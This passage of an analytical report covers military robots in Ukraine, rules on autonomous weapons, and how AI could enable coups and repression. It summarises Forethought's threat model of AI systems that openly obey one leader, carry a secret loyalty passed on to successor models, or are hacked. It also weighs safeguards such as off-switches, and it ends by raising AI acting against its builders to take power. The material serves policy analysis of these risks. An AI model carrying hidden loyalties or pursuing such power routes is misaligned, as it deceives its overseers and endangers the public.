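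Drones that choose their own targets are much rarer. The head of Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1% of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous, according to Bidochko. If that share held for drones, up to 90 of the 9,000 launched each day would be autonomous. But Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, writes that full autonomy is increasingly common among both sides' drones. The accounts may differ because the share is small but growing, or because the two men are counting different things. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning. Some people apply the term to a drone that completes an attack on a target its pilot picked. This report does not, because a person selected the target.

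Jamming gives both armies a strong reason to do without pilots, but a growing number of drones are instead controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The software that would replace pilots also has serious weaknesses. According to Steckler, the best image-recognition models that fit on a small device perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. They struggle to tell a wrecked vehicle from a working one, or a fighter from a civilian. Both armies exploit this with inflatable weapons and fake bunkers, and US Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Even the head of The Fourth Law, an autonomous-drone company, said in January 2026 that claims about drone swarms were "overstated".

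Weak perception and judgement hold back autonomy in the air. Robots' poor ability to handle objects, which keeps them out of kitchens, has barely affected drones, and premise 2 does not hold for air strikes.

### Ground robots

Most of the ground robots in Ukraine look like flatbed trolleys on caterpillar tracks. A typical load is 200 to 300 kg. The Ministry of Defence records their missions in DELTA, its battlefield-management software. These monthly counts come from News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026), *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026) and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*:

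| Month | Ground-robot missions |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | over 2,900 |
| January 2026 | over 7,500 |
| March 2026 | over 9,000 |
| May 2026 | over 14,000 |
| June 2026 | 16,676 |
| August 2026 | over 25,000 |

The running totals roughly agree with the monthly ones. Ukraine counted over 50,000 missions by early June. Adding June's missions gives about 66,000, close to the ministry's figure in *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). The total passed 100,000 by 20 August. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Complete 112,000 Logistics and Evacuation Missions in 2026* gives a later count, which excludes combat missions. Units have a reason to log every mission because they earn points that they can exchange for equipment, but the military verifies the missions before awarding points.

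From January to August, monthly ground-robot missions doubled about every four months. That rate happens to match METR's fastest estimate of how quickly AI's time horizon on software tasks doubles, but mission counts measure how widely Ukraine uses the robots, not how skilled they are. Between January and May, the number of units with ground robots rose from 117 to 230, while missions per unit stayed almost level, at 64 in January and 61 in May, so the early growth came from giving similar machines to more units.

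Very few of the missions involve fighting. Bidochko reports that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of ground robots, about 95% of tasks are supply or evacuation and 2% are combat. If the same share held across the army, August's 25,000 missions would have included about 500 combat missions. Data from one brigade isn't enough to establish that, but the Khartiia corps also reports that supply is its robots' most important role.

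The robots took over supply because the last stretch before the front had become very dangerous. Russian drones watch the roads, so trucks stop well short of the front and soldiers have to carry the goods the rest of the way. Some have had to walk as far as 25 km to reach or leave their positions. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later, or about 1,200 trips a month at 250 kg each. The brigade says robots now carry out all its evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers from the battlefield.

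Robots can be useful for these jobs even if they often fail. One Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six ground robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back after a 64 km journey. A success rate of one in seven would be unacceptable for a taxi, but each failed attempt by a human rescue team could have killed several people.

Ukraine is losing many robots. A manufacturer said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five a day, and CEPA's *Ukraine's drone war comes down to earth* describes roads to the city of Kostyantynivka littered with them. Ukraine can afford these losses because the robots are cheap. One batch of 1,028 cost 487 million hryvnia, or about $11,000 each. At that price, the brigade was losing roughly $22,000 to $55,000 worth of robots a day. The government contracted for 22,000 to 25,000 robots in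 about the first half of 2026, and President Volodymyr Zelensky wants factories to make 50,000 by the end of the year.

Steering the robots takes relatively little labour. A soldier told the Lowy Institute that his unit's robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours moving, or about five hours a trip. At that rate, 25,000 missions a month would take around 123,000 hours of driving, the work of about 770 full-time operators. Loading, repair and planning need many more people, but teleoperation is still practical for an army of hundreds of thousands.

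Most systems that makers call autonomous follow a set path or avoid simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions. The Kyiv School of Economics Institute lists loading and unloading among the next jobs to automate. The robotics lag does matter here, because a trolley that can cross a minefield still can't pick up its own cargo.

The effect on the army's need for soldiers is less certain. In 2024, the General Staff used a model to estimate that ground robots could cut losses in the units they support by up to 30%. Andriy Biletskyi, a corps commander, thinks units that use the robots well could need up to 30% fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80% fewer. These are all predictions, and the 80% figure goes far beyond what the robots, which mostly carry supplies, have achieved so far.

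### The assault north of Dobropillia

Combat missions are a small share of the total, but they include the war's most striking robot operations. In one, reported in July 2026, Ukrainian operators killed a group of five Russian soldiers with three aerial drones and two ground robots armed with large-calibre machine guns, without sending in troops. The soldiers had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and occupied a few small buildings north of Dobropillia, in the Donetsk region. They believed nobody knew they were there, and according to Noone, they would have expected any counterattack to begin with rifle fire from nearby troops.

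The assault shows that machines can defeat a small group of soldiers in buildings without infantry alongside. None of the five machines needed hands. The job was easier than it sounds because the Russians were few and taken by surprise, and because they were behind Ukrainian lines, so the robots didn't have to cross the front to reach them.

People controlled all five machines, so the operation provides no evidence that armed robots can fight autonomously. Each additional machine generally needs another operator, so Ukraine probably used about as many people as it killed. The benefit was that none of its soldiers had to approach the buildings. After an operation like this, people may still have to search the rooms and hold the position.

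Other operations fit this pattern. Khartiia carried out an assault with only robots in late 2024. In April 2026 Zelensky announced that uncrewed machines alone had captured an enemy position for the first time, and in May National Guard troops cleared a fortified position near Kupiansk in the same way. In July an uncrewed boat landed an armed ground robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit. The brigade that ran the raid said the robot engaged targets, but the outcome is unclear.

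The April capture matters for coercive control because it ended in surrender. Zelensky said the Russians had surrendered, in a post quoted in Newsit's *Ουκρανία* (2026), and News Anyway mentions several other surrenders to ground robots. A robot with a gun but no mechanical arms can therefore take control of people who choose to obey it. However, soldiers under fire with no way out have unusually strong reasons to obey, and someone still has to search and guard them afterwards.

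### Humanoids

Humanoids have so far played almost no part in the war. Two Phantom Mk1 robots from the San Francisco company Foundation Robotics have reportedly been tested in Ukraine (Parakilas, 2026, *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*). The company holds $24 million in research contracts to test its robots with the US military. Reports put the Phantom's payload at either 20 or 40 kg and its battery life at two to three hours, and say it is not waterproof. It is unclear how much the robots did without an operator.

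On those figures, a Phantom could not do the ground robots' main job. It would carry a fifteenth to a fifth of their usual load, and its battery would run out about halfway through a five-hour supply trip. A tracked robot took 12 hours to complete an evacuation near Pokrovsk in March 2026. Rain or a flooded trench could disable a machine that isn't waterproof.

In July 2026 Ukraine opened a grant competition for humanoid robot designs, with the stated aim of automating as much of the front line as possible. Its army warns that humanoids are heavy, expensive and prone to falling over. In September Mykhailo Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, challenged developers to achieve the first "confirmed battlefield result using a humanoid robot" within six months, which implies that nobody had yet done so. Even if someone meets the deadline, one successful mission would be little evidence that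 an army should buy thousands of the machines.

The argument for humanoid robots is that trenches, stairs, vehicles and tools are built for people. A humanoid that could use them might do the digging, climbing and searching that a tracked trolley can't do, and an army wouldn't need a separate machine for each job. But wheels and tracks are simpler and cheaper, and a low vehicle is harder to see and hit than an upright figure. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, expects the simpler machines to keep winning out over humanoids. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, told Noone that four-legged robots are much more likely to reach the front than humanoids.

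The case against humanoid robots is stronger for now. It is decisive for supply and guarding, which machines without legs or arms already do. For work inside buildings, the human form would be an advantage, but only if the robot had the manipulation skills that current humanoids lack.

### What else limits military robots

Remotely operated robots depend on a reliable connection. Makers designed many early ground robots for a range of two to five kilometres, but supply routes now run 15 to 20. Operators switch between radio, cables, relay drones and the Starlink satellite network. Since mid-2026 Russia has used new equipment to jam Starlink's frequencies, and a robot that loses its video link can end up stranded in a crater. Starlink's owner can also cut users off, as it did in February 2026 when it blocked the Russian military from using its terminals. This gave Ukraine an advantage in operating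 robots at long range.

If jamming becomes cheaper, the pressure for autonomy will grow. Tollast expects Ukraine to "probably crack the problem at scale". The low share of autonomous systems could then rise quickly, although navigation software still works poorly on ground churned up by shelling. Rain, dust and smoke can also block a camera's view.

Repair and maintenance also take people. An American company's representative told Steckler that the catapults that launch larger drones in Ukraine break after about 20 launches. Fitting new AI software to drones from many makers takes hours of engineering work.

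Steckler mainly examines why the US military is slow to adopt autonomous drones. He sorts the reasons into eight barriers and judges which would persist through a major war.

| Barrier | Example | What a major war would do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Image recognition performs worse on small devices | Bring in money and talent, but perhaps not solve the hardest problems |
| Military culture | The Army treated drones as helpers for helicopters | Break down resistance after early setbacks |
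| Bureaucracy | A programme promised thousands of drones and delivered hundreds | Speed up decisions |
| Politics | Congress blocked the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Remove most opposition quickly |
| Industry | One maker puts the cost of building in the US at 100 times as much | Raise output, but leave shortages of magnets, batteries and basic chips |
| Testing | An uncrewed helicopter first flew in 2013 and entered service in 2019 | Shorten tests, but not abolish them |
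| Integration | A ship's captain put off an AI update during fighting in 2024 | Leave months or years of training and reorganisation |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Speed up approval, but keep commanders responsible |

Steckler experienced the cultural barrier himself. From 2014 to 2025 the Army paired Apache attack helicopters with Shadow drones. The drones took too long to launch and couldn't fly in the same weather as the helicopters, and some units left them behind when they deployed. The Army still named his squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

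Wartime urgency has shortened the testing and approval of uncrewed systems in Ukraine. The process took one to two years before 2022 and now sometimes takes two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if something fails, "we simply stop using it". This approach works for cheap machines that a person controls, because a bad one costs little and its operator can break off the attack. An autonomous weapon needs more testing because it could mistake its own side for the enemy. But the Pentagon has been lowering the testing barrier even in peacetime. A May 2025 memorandum cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74% and the office's budget by 80%.

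The US can also field a simple design quickly. In summer 2025 a company with perhaps 15 employees won a $30 million contract to make a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. American forces were using it in combat less than a year later.

Only the technical barrier and part of the industrial one concern what machines can do or how many factories can make. The other barriers, and the rest of the industrial one, come from laws, habits and organisation. These slow the US military down, but they offer less protection the more threatened a government feels, and an army without such habits would face fewer of them. Steckler would reply that wartime urgency can come too late, since nobody can quickly build the missing factories or retrain a whole army.

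Software faces fewer of these obstacles. The US military's Maven system helps analysts find and process targets. An official said that computer vision raised its output from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that Anthropic's Claude models raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. According to Steckler, AI targeting greatly sped up the bombing but brought no strategic success. The speedup required no new robots, which fits Scharre's expectation that AI will mainly change command and control.

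### Rules on autonomous weapons

US policy allows autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon's main rule on them, Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and Steckler calls the rule loose by design. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg report.

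Military doctrine is moving towards less human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, another version of the Bloomberg report, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. A person currently starts each action, but the revised principles envisage systems in which AI starts the action and a person monitors it. They add that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", and warn of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon responded that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical decisions. That can be true of its present systems even if the doctrine plans for more autonomous ones.

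On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command. Its purpose is to fix a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Kommersant's *Хегсет объявил о создании командования по развитию автономного оружия* reports that it should be fully working in October 2027. An internal memo set near-term deadlines for the work on 30 November, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command could reduce several of Steckler's barriers, especially culture and bureaucracy, but it can't supply magnets or better image recognition.

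AI companies have tried to set their own limits. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company demanded contract safeguards on the use of AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. By the start of October a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, C4ISRNET reported. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed Pentagon contracts without the safeguards Anthropic wanted, and both faced criticism and resignations. One company's refusal therefore does little to restrain a government that can buy a similar model elsewhere. A joint refusal by all the leading companies might do more.

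No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. A group of government experts adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after three years of work, according to a United Nations transcript. In October, 163 states backed a call in the UN General Assembly to negotiate an instrument.

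The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November and reached a compromise early on 21 November. They gave the expert group two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 states had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia's procedural objections had also forced several meetings to be cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

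The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" because states had at last agreed to draft a text. Human Rights Watch accused the states of putting off the problem. The critics have the stronger case on timing, because Ukraine's monthly ground-robot missions more than tripled in seven months, while the new mandate gives states two years to produce a text that may not be binding.

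The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. Such a treaty would cover some of the weapons that need the least physical skill. But people operated all the machines in the assault north of Dobropillia, so none was an autonomous weapon. A state could obey the treaty and still build a very large armed force of remotely operated machines, as long as it could find people willing to operate them.

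## Repression and seizures of power

Many rulers have had enough weapons but too few people willing to use them. A president can order troops to fire on a crowd, but the troops sometimes refuse. Machines that needed no operators would remove that obstacle.

### How Marcos lost his army

The fall of Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines shows how refusals can bring down a ruler. In February 1986 Marcos, president for 20 years, claimed to have won an election that observers considered fraudulent. On 22 February his defence minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and the deputy chief of the armed forces, Fidel Ramos, broke with him and shut themselves in two military camps in Manila with a few hundred soldiers. Marcos still had a far larger force. The archbishop of Manila asked people over the radio to protect the rebels, and a huge crowd filled the avenue between the camps.

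The next day marines arrived in armoured vehicles. Civilians knelt in front of them, prayed and offered the crews food, and the marines turned back without firing. On 24 February a marine officer with artillery received orders to shell the rebels. He stalled, saying his men were still positioning the guns. Helicopter crews that the government expected to attack the camp landed inside it and joined the rebellion. Marcos fled the country the following evening.

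Driving into a crowd, firing artillery and attacking from a helicopter need little or no manipulation, the skill in which robots lag most. If Marcos had owned autonomous vehicles and aircraft, that lag would not have protected the people on the avenue. They were saved because every weapon had a crew that could refuse to attack.

### What the research on defection shows

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011), the best-known work on this subject, includes the Philippines as a case study. It compared violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and reported that the nonviolent ones succeeded more than twice as often, partly because peaceful movements attract more people and win over some of the regime's supporters, including members of the armed forces. Soldiers tend to unite behind the regime when a movement attacks them, according to a review of the book in E-International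 Relations.

The book's numbers warrant caution. According to the review, defections by security forces raise a campaign's chance of success by 60%, but Levine, in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, writes that 60% of the larger nonviolent campaigns achieve defections. Chenoweth and Stephan also published corrected tables in April 2026.

The main finding is now disputed. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed the data and found that the book had misreported some results in its own favour. Other results changed when they modestly altered the statistical model. They conclude that the data give no clear basis for saying that peaceful campaigns are much more effective than violent ones, though they don't claim that peaceful protest backfires.

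The choice of cases may also make peaceful movements look more successful than they are. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) discusses how researchers can overlook campaigns because they search where information is easiest to find. A protest that police crush within days may leave few records. A newer dataset contains nearly three times as many nonviolent episodes as one that Chenoweth helped to build, and many of the additions failed. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab also estimates that governments have defeated about 90% of mass movements for democracy since 2010.

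This dispute is about whether peaceful campaigns work better than violent ones. It doesn't affect the simpler point that a ruler can't use force on a large scale if enough of the people who must carry it out refuse.

Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that peaceful campaigns make soldiers and police more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support for it, while desertion and switching sides are more likely during violent campaigns. They explain the difference by what soldiers stand to lose by repressing people, by fighting and by leaving. The artillery officer in Manila, who was shirking, fits this pattern, but the helicopter crews are an exception because they switched sides in a mostly peaceful uprising.

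### How rulers buy loyalty

Rulers know that an army strong enough to protect them can also remove them. In 1958 the Iraqi monarchy mobilised troops to support the king of Jordan, but the troops marched on Baghdad instead and killed the royal family, among others.

Saddam Hussein tried to avoid the same end. After the Gulf War of 1991, facing uprisings and American calls for a coup, he created the Special Republican Guard under his younger son. He filled it with Sunni Arabs, members of loyal tribes and relatives from his home region. These men had a strong reason to defend him because they expected to lose a great deal if he fell, and he stayed in power until a foreign invasion removed him.

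*Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022) uses this history to illustrate a general argument that forces personally loyal to a dictator make mass uprisings rarer, repress them more violently when they occur, and make democracy less likely afterwards. Favouring relatives and allies can produce incompetent officers, but this matters much less against unarmed protesters than in a war, because shooting protesters takes loyalty more than skill. A former mercenary in Libya recalled that killing three or four people at the front of a crowd made everyone else run.

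Kingma Neu (2021) studied campaigns between 1950 and 2011 and found instead that a dictator's personal control of the security forces makes the military more likely to be disloyal. Both findings could be right if favoured units become more loyal while officers the dictator passed over become less so. In that case, the dictator can trust only a small part of the army.

### How AI could replace loyal people

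Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI would remove the need to buy loyalty. They describe three ways it could help one person or a small group take power.

The first is *singular loyalty*, where AI systems openly obey one leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. An army facing a dangerous rival might hurry to replace soldiers with robots and train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state. If nobody specifies which comes first, the robots may carry out an illegal order from the head of state.

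The second is *secret loyalty*, in which an AI system appears to serve an institution but actually serves someone else, such as the head of the company that built it. If that company also uses AI to develop its next models, the executive could tell the current model to pass its hidden loyalty on to them. Military systems eventually built this way could be disloyal even if the army had inspected every one. When they wrote, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without being noticed, because it took a lot of technical work and the deception was easy to discover. They expect AI that automates research to make it easier.

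The third is *exclusive access* to AI much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking, persuasion or weapons design. A few executives or officials could gain this access if companies withheld their strongest models from the public for safety reasons and then replaced most of their own researchers with AI.

The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers completely, so it assumes that the robotics lag has ended. It is useful to ask which of the resulting coups could happen before the lag ends.

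### Which coups need robots

Forethought describes four paths that use military AI and two that resemble older coups. The table lists all six. Its judgements about the machines are based on the earlier ratings of each job.

| Path | Machines it needs | Does the lag delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI openly obeys one leader | Autonomous drones and vehicles to threaten or kill, capable robots to search and hold buildings | Partly |
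| Military AI is secretly loyal to an outsider | The same | Partly |
| Someone hacks military AI | The same to seize power with it, none to disable the defenders' machines | Partly |
| Someone secretly builds a private force | Drones for the attack, capable robots to make them | Yes, mainly in the factory |
| An elected leader dismantles checks on power | None | No |
| Officers stage a coup with AI's help | None beyond the soldiers' own weapons | No |

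On the first two paths, the plotters don't need to control the whole army. Sixty troops overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Few humanoids exist, but they already outnumber those forces. However, such coups work because the rest of the army stays in its barracks, often because it believes the plotters have wide support. Sixty robots outside a palace would not give other officers the same reason to think their colleagues approved. The plotters might then need many more robots to win a fight that human plotters usually avoid.

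Hacking offers a way round this problem. If the defending forces also depend on AI, a hacker can stop them from intervening without controlling any armed machines. Forethought thinks one weakness could disable a large part of an army, because a single company's AI systems might design most of its equipment and reuse the same software. A coup could then combine a cyberattack with a small group of human soldiers, and the lag in robotics would not protect against it.

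A secret private army faces the greatest physical obstacle. Raising one today takes many people and a long time, so somebody would notice. In Forethought's example, the head of an AI company orders a robot workforce to build tiny drones, which attack military and government leaders and then patrol the capital. The robots would need capable hands to build the drones, even though the drones themselves need none. An ordinary manufacturer can automate nine jobs in ten and hire people for the tenth, but a plotter can't do so safely because any of those workers could go to the police. The lag in robotics therefore makes such a plot harder as long as even a few of the jobs still require people.

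The last two paths need neither robots nor drones. In one scenario, a head of state with exclusive access to powerful AI wins elections by a landslide, watches and prosecutes opponents, and blames a foreign country for a cyberattack that he ordered. He uses the attack to justify emergency powers and finally dissolves the legislature. In the other, plotters hack the AI system that most officers consult for advice and use it to tell them all that a coup already has broad support. Both schemes still rely on people. The head of state needs police who will enforce the dissolution, or at least not resist it, so he has to use AI to persuade or deceive them rather than replace them.

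In April 2025, Forethought reported that many researchers and industry leaders consider it plausible that AI will surpass human experts within five or ten years, meaning by 2030 or 2035. It gives no separate date for robot soldiers. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid costs about $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 after mass production, but price is not the main obstacle to a robot that can make an arrest. If the lag continues, coups that use AI for strategy and hacking would become possible first, followed by coups that use autonomous drones and then coups that rely on robot infantry.

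### How many people a robot force needs

Suppose a government employs 100,000 people for internal security, each working 40 hours a week, for a total of four million hours a week. If teleoperated robots do the same work at the same speed, people still have to steer them for four million hours a week, which takes 100,000 operators. The government needs only about 29,000 robots, because each can run for 20 hours a day.

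The table shows how the number of people changes as the robots become more autonomous. It assumes, for illustration, one technician for every ten robots.

| Type of force | Officers, operators or supervisors | Technicians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on the street | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Teleoperated robots | 100,000 | 2,900 | 102,900 |
| One supervisor for ten robots | 10,000 | 2,900 | 12,900 |
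| One supervisor for 100 robots | 1,000 | 2,900 | 3,900 |
| Fully autonomous robots | 0 | 2,900 | 2,900 |

Better robot bodies alone move a government from the first row to the second, which slightly increases the number of people it needs, and only autonomy reduces that number. A government with excellent humanoids could still depend on human operators, while one with crude autonomous machines on wheels could do without operators for the jobs those machines can do.

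The reduction also lets a ruler be choosier about who controls the robots. Suppose 15,000 of the original 100,000 would obey any order, however brutal. If the robots are teleoperated, the ruler can rely on only 15% of the force, but if each person can supervise ten robots, those 15,000 are more than enough to run all of it. Saddam Hussein's most trusted guards could protect him but could not police all of Iraq, whereas a similar group with autonomous robots could do far more.

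However, one supervisor for ten robots may not be enough in an uprising. The ratio is plausible in warehouses because few robots need help at the same time. If a riot confused half of a ruler's robots at once, each supervisor would have five robots waiting for instructions. The ruler would have to keep extra operators for emergencies, and those operators would be the people most likely to be ordered to shoot.

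Technicians can refuse too, but their refusal takes effect more slowly than a soldier's because robots keep running until they need repairs. If police robots needed servicing as often as the armed robot that held a position in Ukraine, a strike by technicians could stop them within days. That might be soon enough to bring down a government, though it might be too late to save a crowd from the robots.

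### Whether remote operators refuse less often

No government has yet put down an uprising mainly with teleoperated robots, so the evidence is indirect. Experiments on obedience by the psychologist Stanley Milgram in the early 1960s suggest that people are more willing to follow orders to hurt someone when that person is farther away. Participants believed they were giving a man increasingly strong electric shocks. When he was in another room and they could neither see him nor hear his voice, 65% continued to the maximum. This fell to 40% when he was in the same room, and to 30% when they had to hold his hand on a metal plate.

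Distance from the person giving orders, by contrast, reduced obedience. When the experimenter left and gave instructions by telephone, only about a fifth of participants continued to the end. A control room would therefore encourage obedience in both ways, because the victims are far away and a superior is nearby. Each of these versions had only about 40 participants, and later researchers have questioned how many of them believed the shocks were real. The results suggest which conditions make obedience more likely, but they can't be used to predict how often a police operator would refuse.

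Dahl and colleagues' account of costs also suggests that robot operators would refuse orders less often than soldiers on the street. An operator in a control room is not in danger, so they would not desert out of fear. They also would not meet a cousin in the crowd or accept food from a protester. Switching sides would be harder too, because a commander could lock an operator out and give the robot to someone else within seconds, whereas Marcos could not replace his helicopter crews in mid-flight.

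However, distance does not remove every reason to refuse. Drone crews may watch the same person for days and then see the results of a strike in detail, and some American operators have left the service and publicly opposed the programme. Being out of danger could also make operators less violent, since nobody has to shoot to protect a machine. And if all the operators work in a few buildings, a walkout or a power cut in one of them could stop thousands of robots.

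Remote operators would probably refuse orders less often than police on the street. Replacing soldiers with teleoperated machines weakens the check that human refusal provides, and full autonomy removes almost all of it.

### Safeguards for military robots

Most of Forethought's proposals for military robots are meant to restore that check by other means. One is to divide control, so that no single person can command enough machines to stage a coup. Orders could pass through several officials, or need the approval of several senior ones, possibly with a judge able to veto them.

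Another proposal is to buy robots from several manufacturers that use AI from different developers. Using several manufacturers isn't enough, because one developer's secretly loyal AI could have helped design all their products. The robots should also have a remote off-switch under human control, built from fixed code that works even if the neural network misbehaves. The same rules should apply to civilian robots that an owner could quickly turn into a fighting force.

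Whoever controls the off-switch could turn off the robots that would otherwise defend the government, so control of the switch needs to be divided too.

The hardest proposal to carry out is making robots follow the law and refuse illegal orders. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for checking that those instructions are lawful. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a legislature may each claim that the law is on their side. A robot that simply obeys the president could carry out a coup, and training it to obey a committee of judges would give that committee the same power. If the robot relies on its own reading of the law, a leader could search for a loophole that human soldiers would have dismissed. Forethought doesn't claim to have solved this, but it recommends testing the robots' rules against as many strange and disputed cases as possible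 before deployment.

A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that some leaders seize power only when they see an easy opportunity, so even removable safeguards could prevent many attempts. It also expects contract terms to last, because a government can't on its own change the terms it has agreed with a supplier. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this less convincing, since other companies signed contracts without the limits Anthropic wanted.

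The safeguards would be easiest to introduce before armies depend on the machines. Forethought wants them in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup. AI could reach that point well before robots can replace soldiers, as the last two rows of the table of paths show.

### What police and border robots do

Police robots mostly watch, carry things and talk to people. In November 2025 the Chinese company UBTech announced a contract worth 264 million yuan (about $37 million) to supply humanoid robots for border crossings in Guangxi, which borders Vietnam. Their planned jobs included guiding travellers, helping with patrols and moving goods. In Shenzhen the same year, a humanoid walked the streets beside police officers and waved at passers-by. Thai police stationed a robot linked to face-recognition cameras at a festival in April 2025.

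Police in the United States use four-legged robots to look inside buildings before tactical teams enter, and many departments send drones to emergency calls ahead of officers. On the Mexican border, towers with radar and cameras automatically detect people and alert border agents, who drive there to make the arrests. New York's police tried a wheeled robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023. It couldn't use stairs, officers had to accompany it, and the police retired it within months.

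Prison robots have had similar limits. A robot tested in South Korea in 2012 was supposed to detect fights and suicide attempts and let guards speak to prisoners, but it could not restrain anyone.

However, robots can apply force without hands. In 2022 the Israeli army installed guns above a Palestinian refugee camp in the West Bank. A soldier operated them remotely, and they could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets.

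Rules on arming such machines are patchy. In 2016 Dallas police killed a gunman with an explosive carried by a bomb-disposal robot. San Francisco's legislators voted in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015 but not less lethal ones. In 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and Unitree, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots. The promise covers the companies' own actions and can't physically stop a buyer from adding a weapon.

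A treaty on autonomous weapons might not apply to domestic repression. States are negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which covers armed conflict but excludes riots and similar internal disturbances. A government could accept strict limits on its army's robots and still give armed ones to its police.

### Surveillance as a substitute for force

A ruler who can identify opponents early needs much less force. Suppose breaking up a crowd of 50,000 would take 5,000 police. If surveillance reveals the 100 organisers in advance, ten teams of six officers, each making one arrest a night, can arrest them all in ten nights. The ruler then needs 60 loyal officers instead of 5,000, and none of them has to face a crowd.

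Chin and colleagues describe how this worked in Turkmenistan without advanced AI. The president filled the security services with loyalists and members of his clan, and the services broke up a protest of a few hundred people in 1995 before it could grow. Expecting such treatment also keeps people at home, partly because each person doubts that others will turn up. Major peaceful uprisings occur in fewer than 4% of years across all dictatorships.

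AI could extend these methods by doing the work of the informers and clerks. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they can't fully use because they lack staff. Cheap AI could read millions of messages, find minor offences by the ruler's critics and prepare a case against each of them. Some punishments also don't need an officer to carry them out. Chinese courts, for example, can put people who ignore their judgments on a list that stops them from buying plane tickets. The robotics lag doesn't protect people from a government that can block their bank cards, phones and travel from a computer.

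The main reply is that somebody still has to deal with the people the software identifies. According to a leaked Chinese police bulletin from June 2017, a data system in Xinjiang flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious in one week. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to what they called education and training, and placed 706 in criminal detention. Officers therefore had to find, take away and lock up more than 2,300 people a day. Better surveillance increased the demand for police because it identified more people to detain.

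This reply is strong where a government wants to detain a large part of the population, or where so many people defy it that arresting the organisers is not enough. It is also strong in an occupied country, where the occupier may lack reliable records and local police willing to help. Soldiers have to search houses and guard prisoners, and robots can't yet take over that work.

The lag in robotics is a much weaker constraint on a government that already has a loyal core of police and wants to silence a few hundred critics, because it has enough officers to do so. It can use AI to decide where to send them, and armed drones or fixed guns could threaten anyone who gathers to stop them, even if robots never become able to handcuff people.

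## Whether an AI would need robots to take power

In every coup and crackdown described so far, a person used AI as a tool. An AI system might also act against the wishes of everyone who built or used it. Depending on its goal, it would need to do harm, gain control, or keep itself running without people. The robotics lag affects each of these differently.

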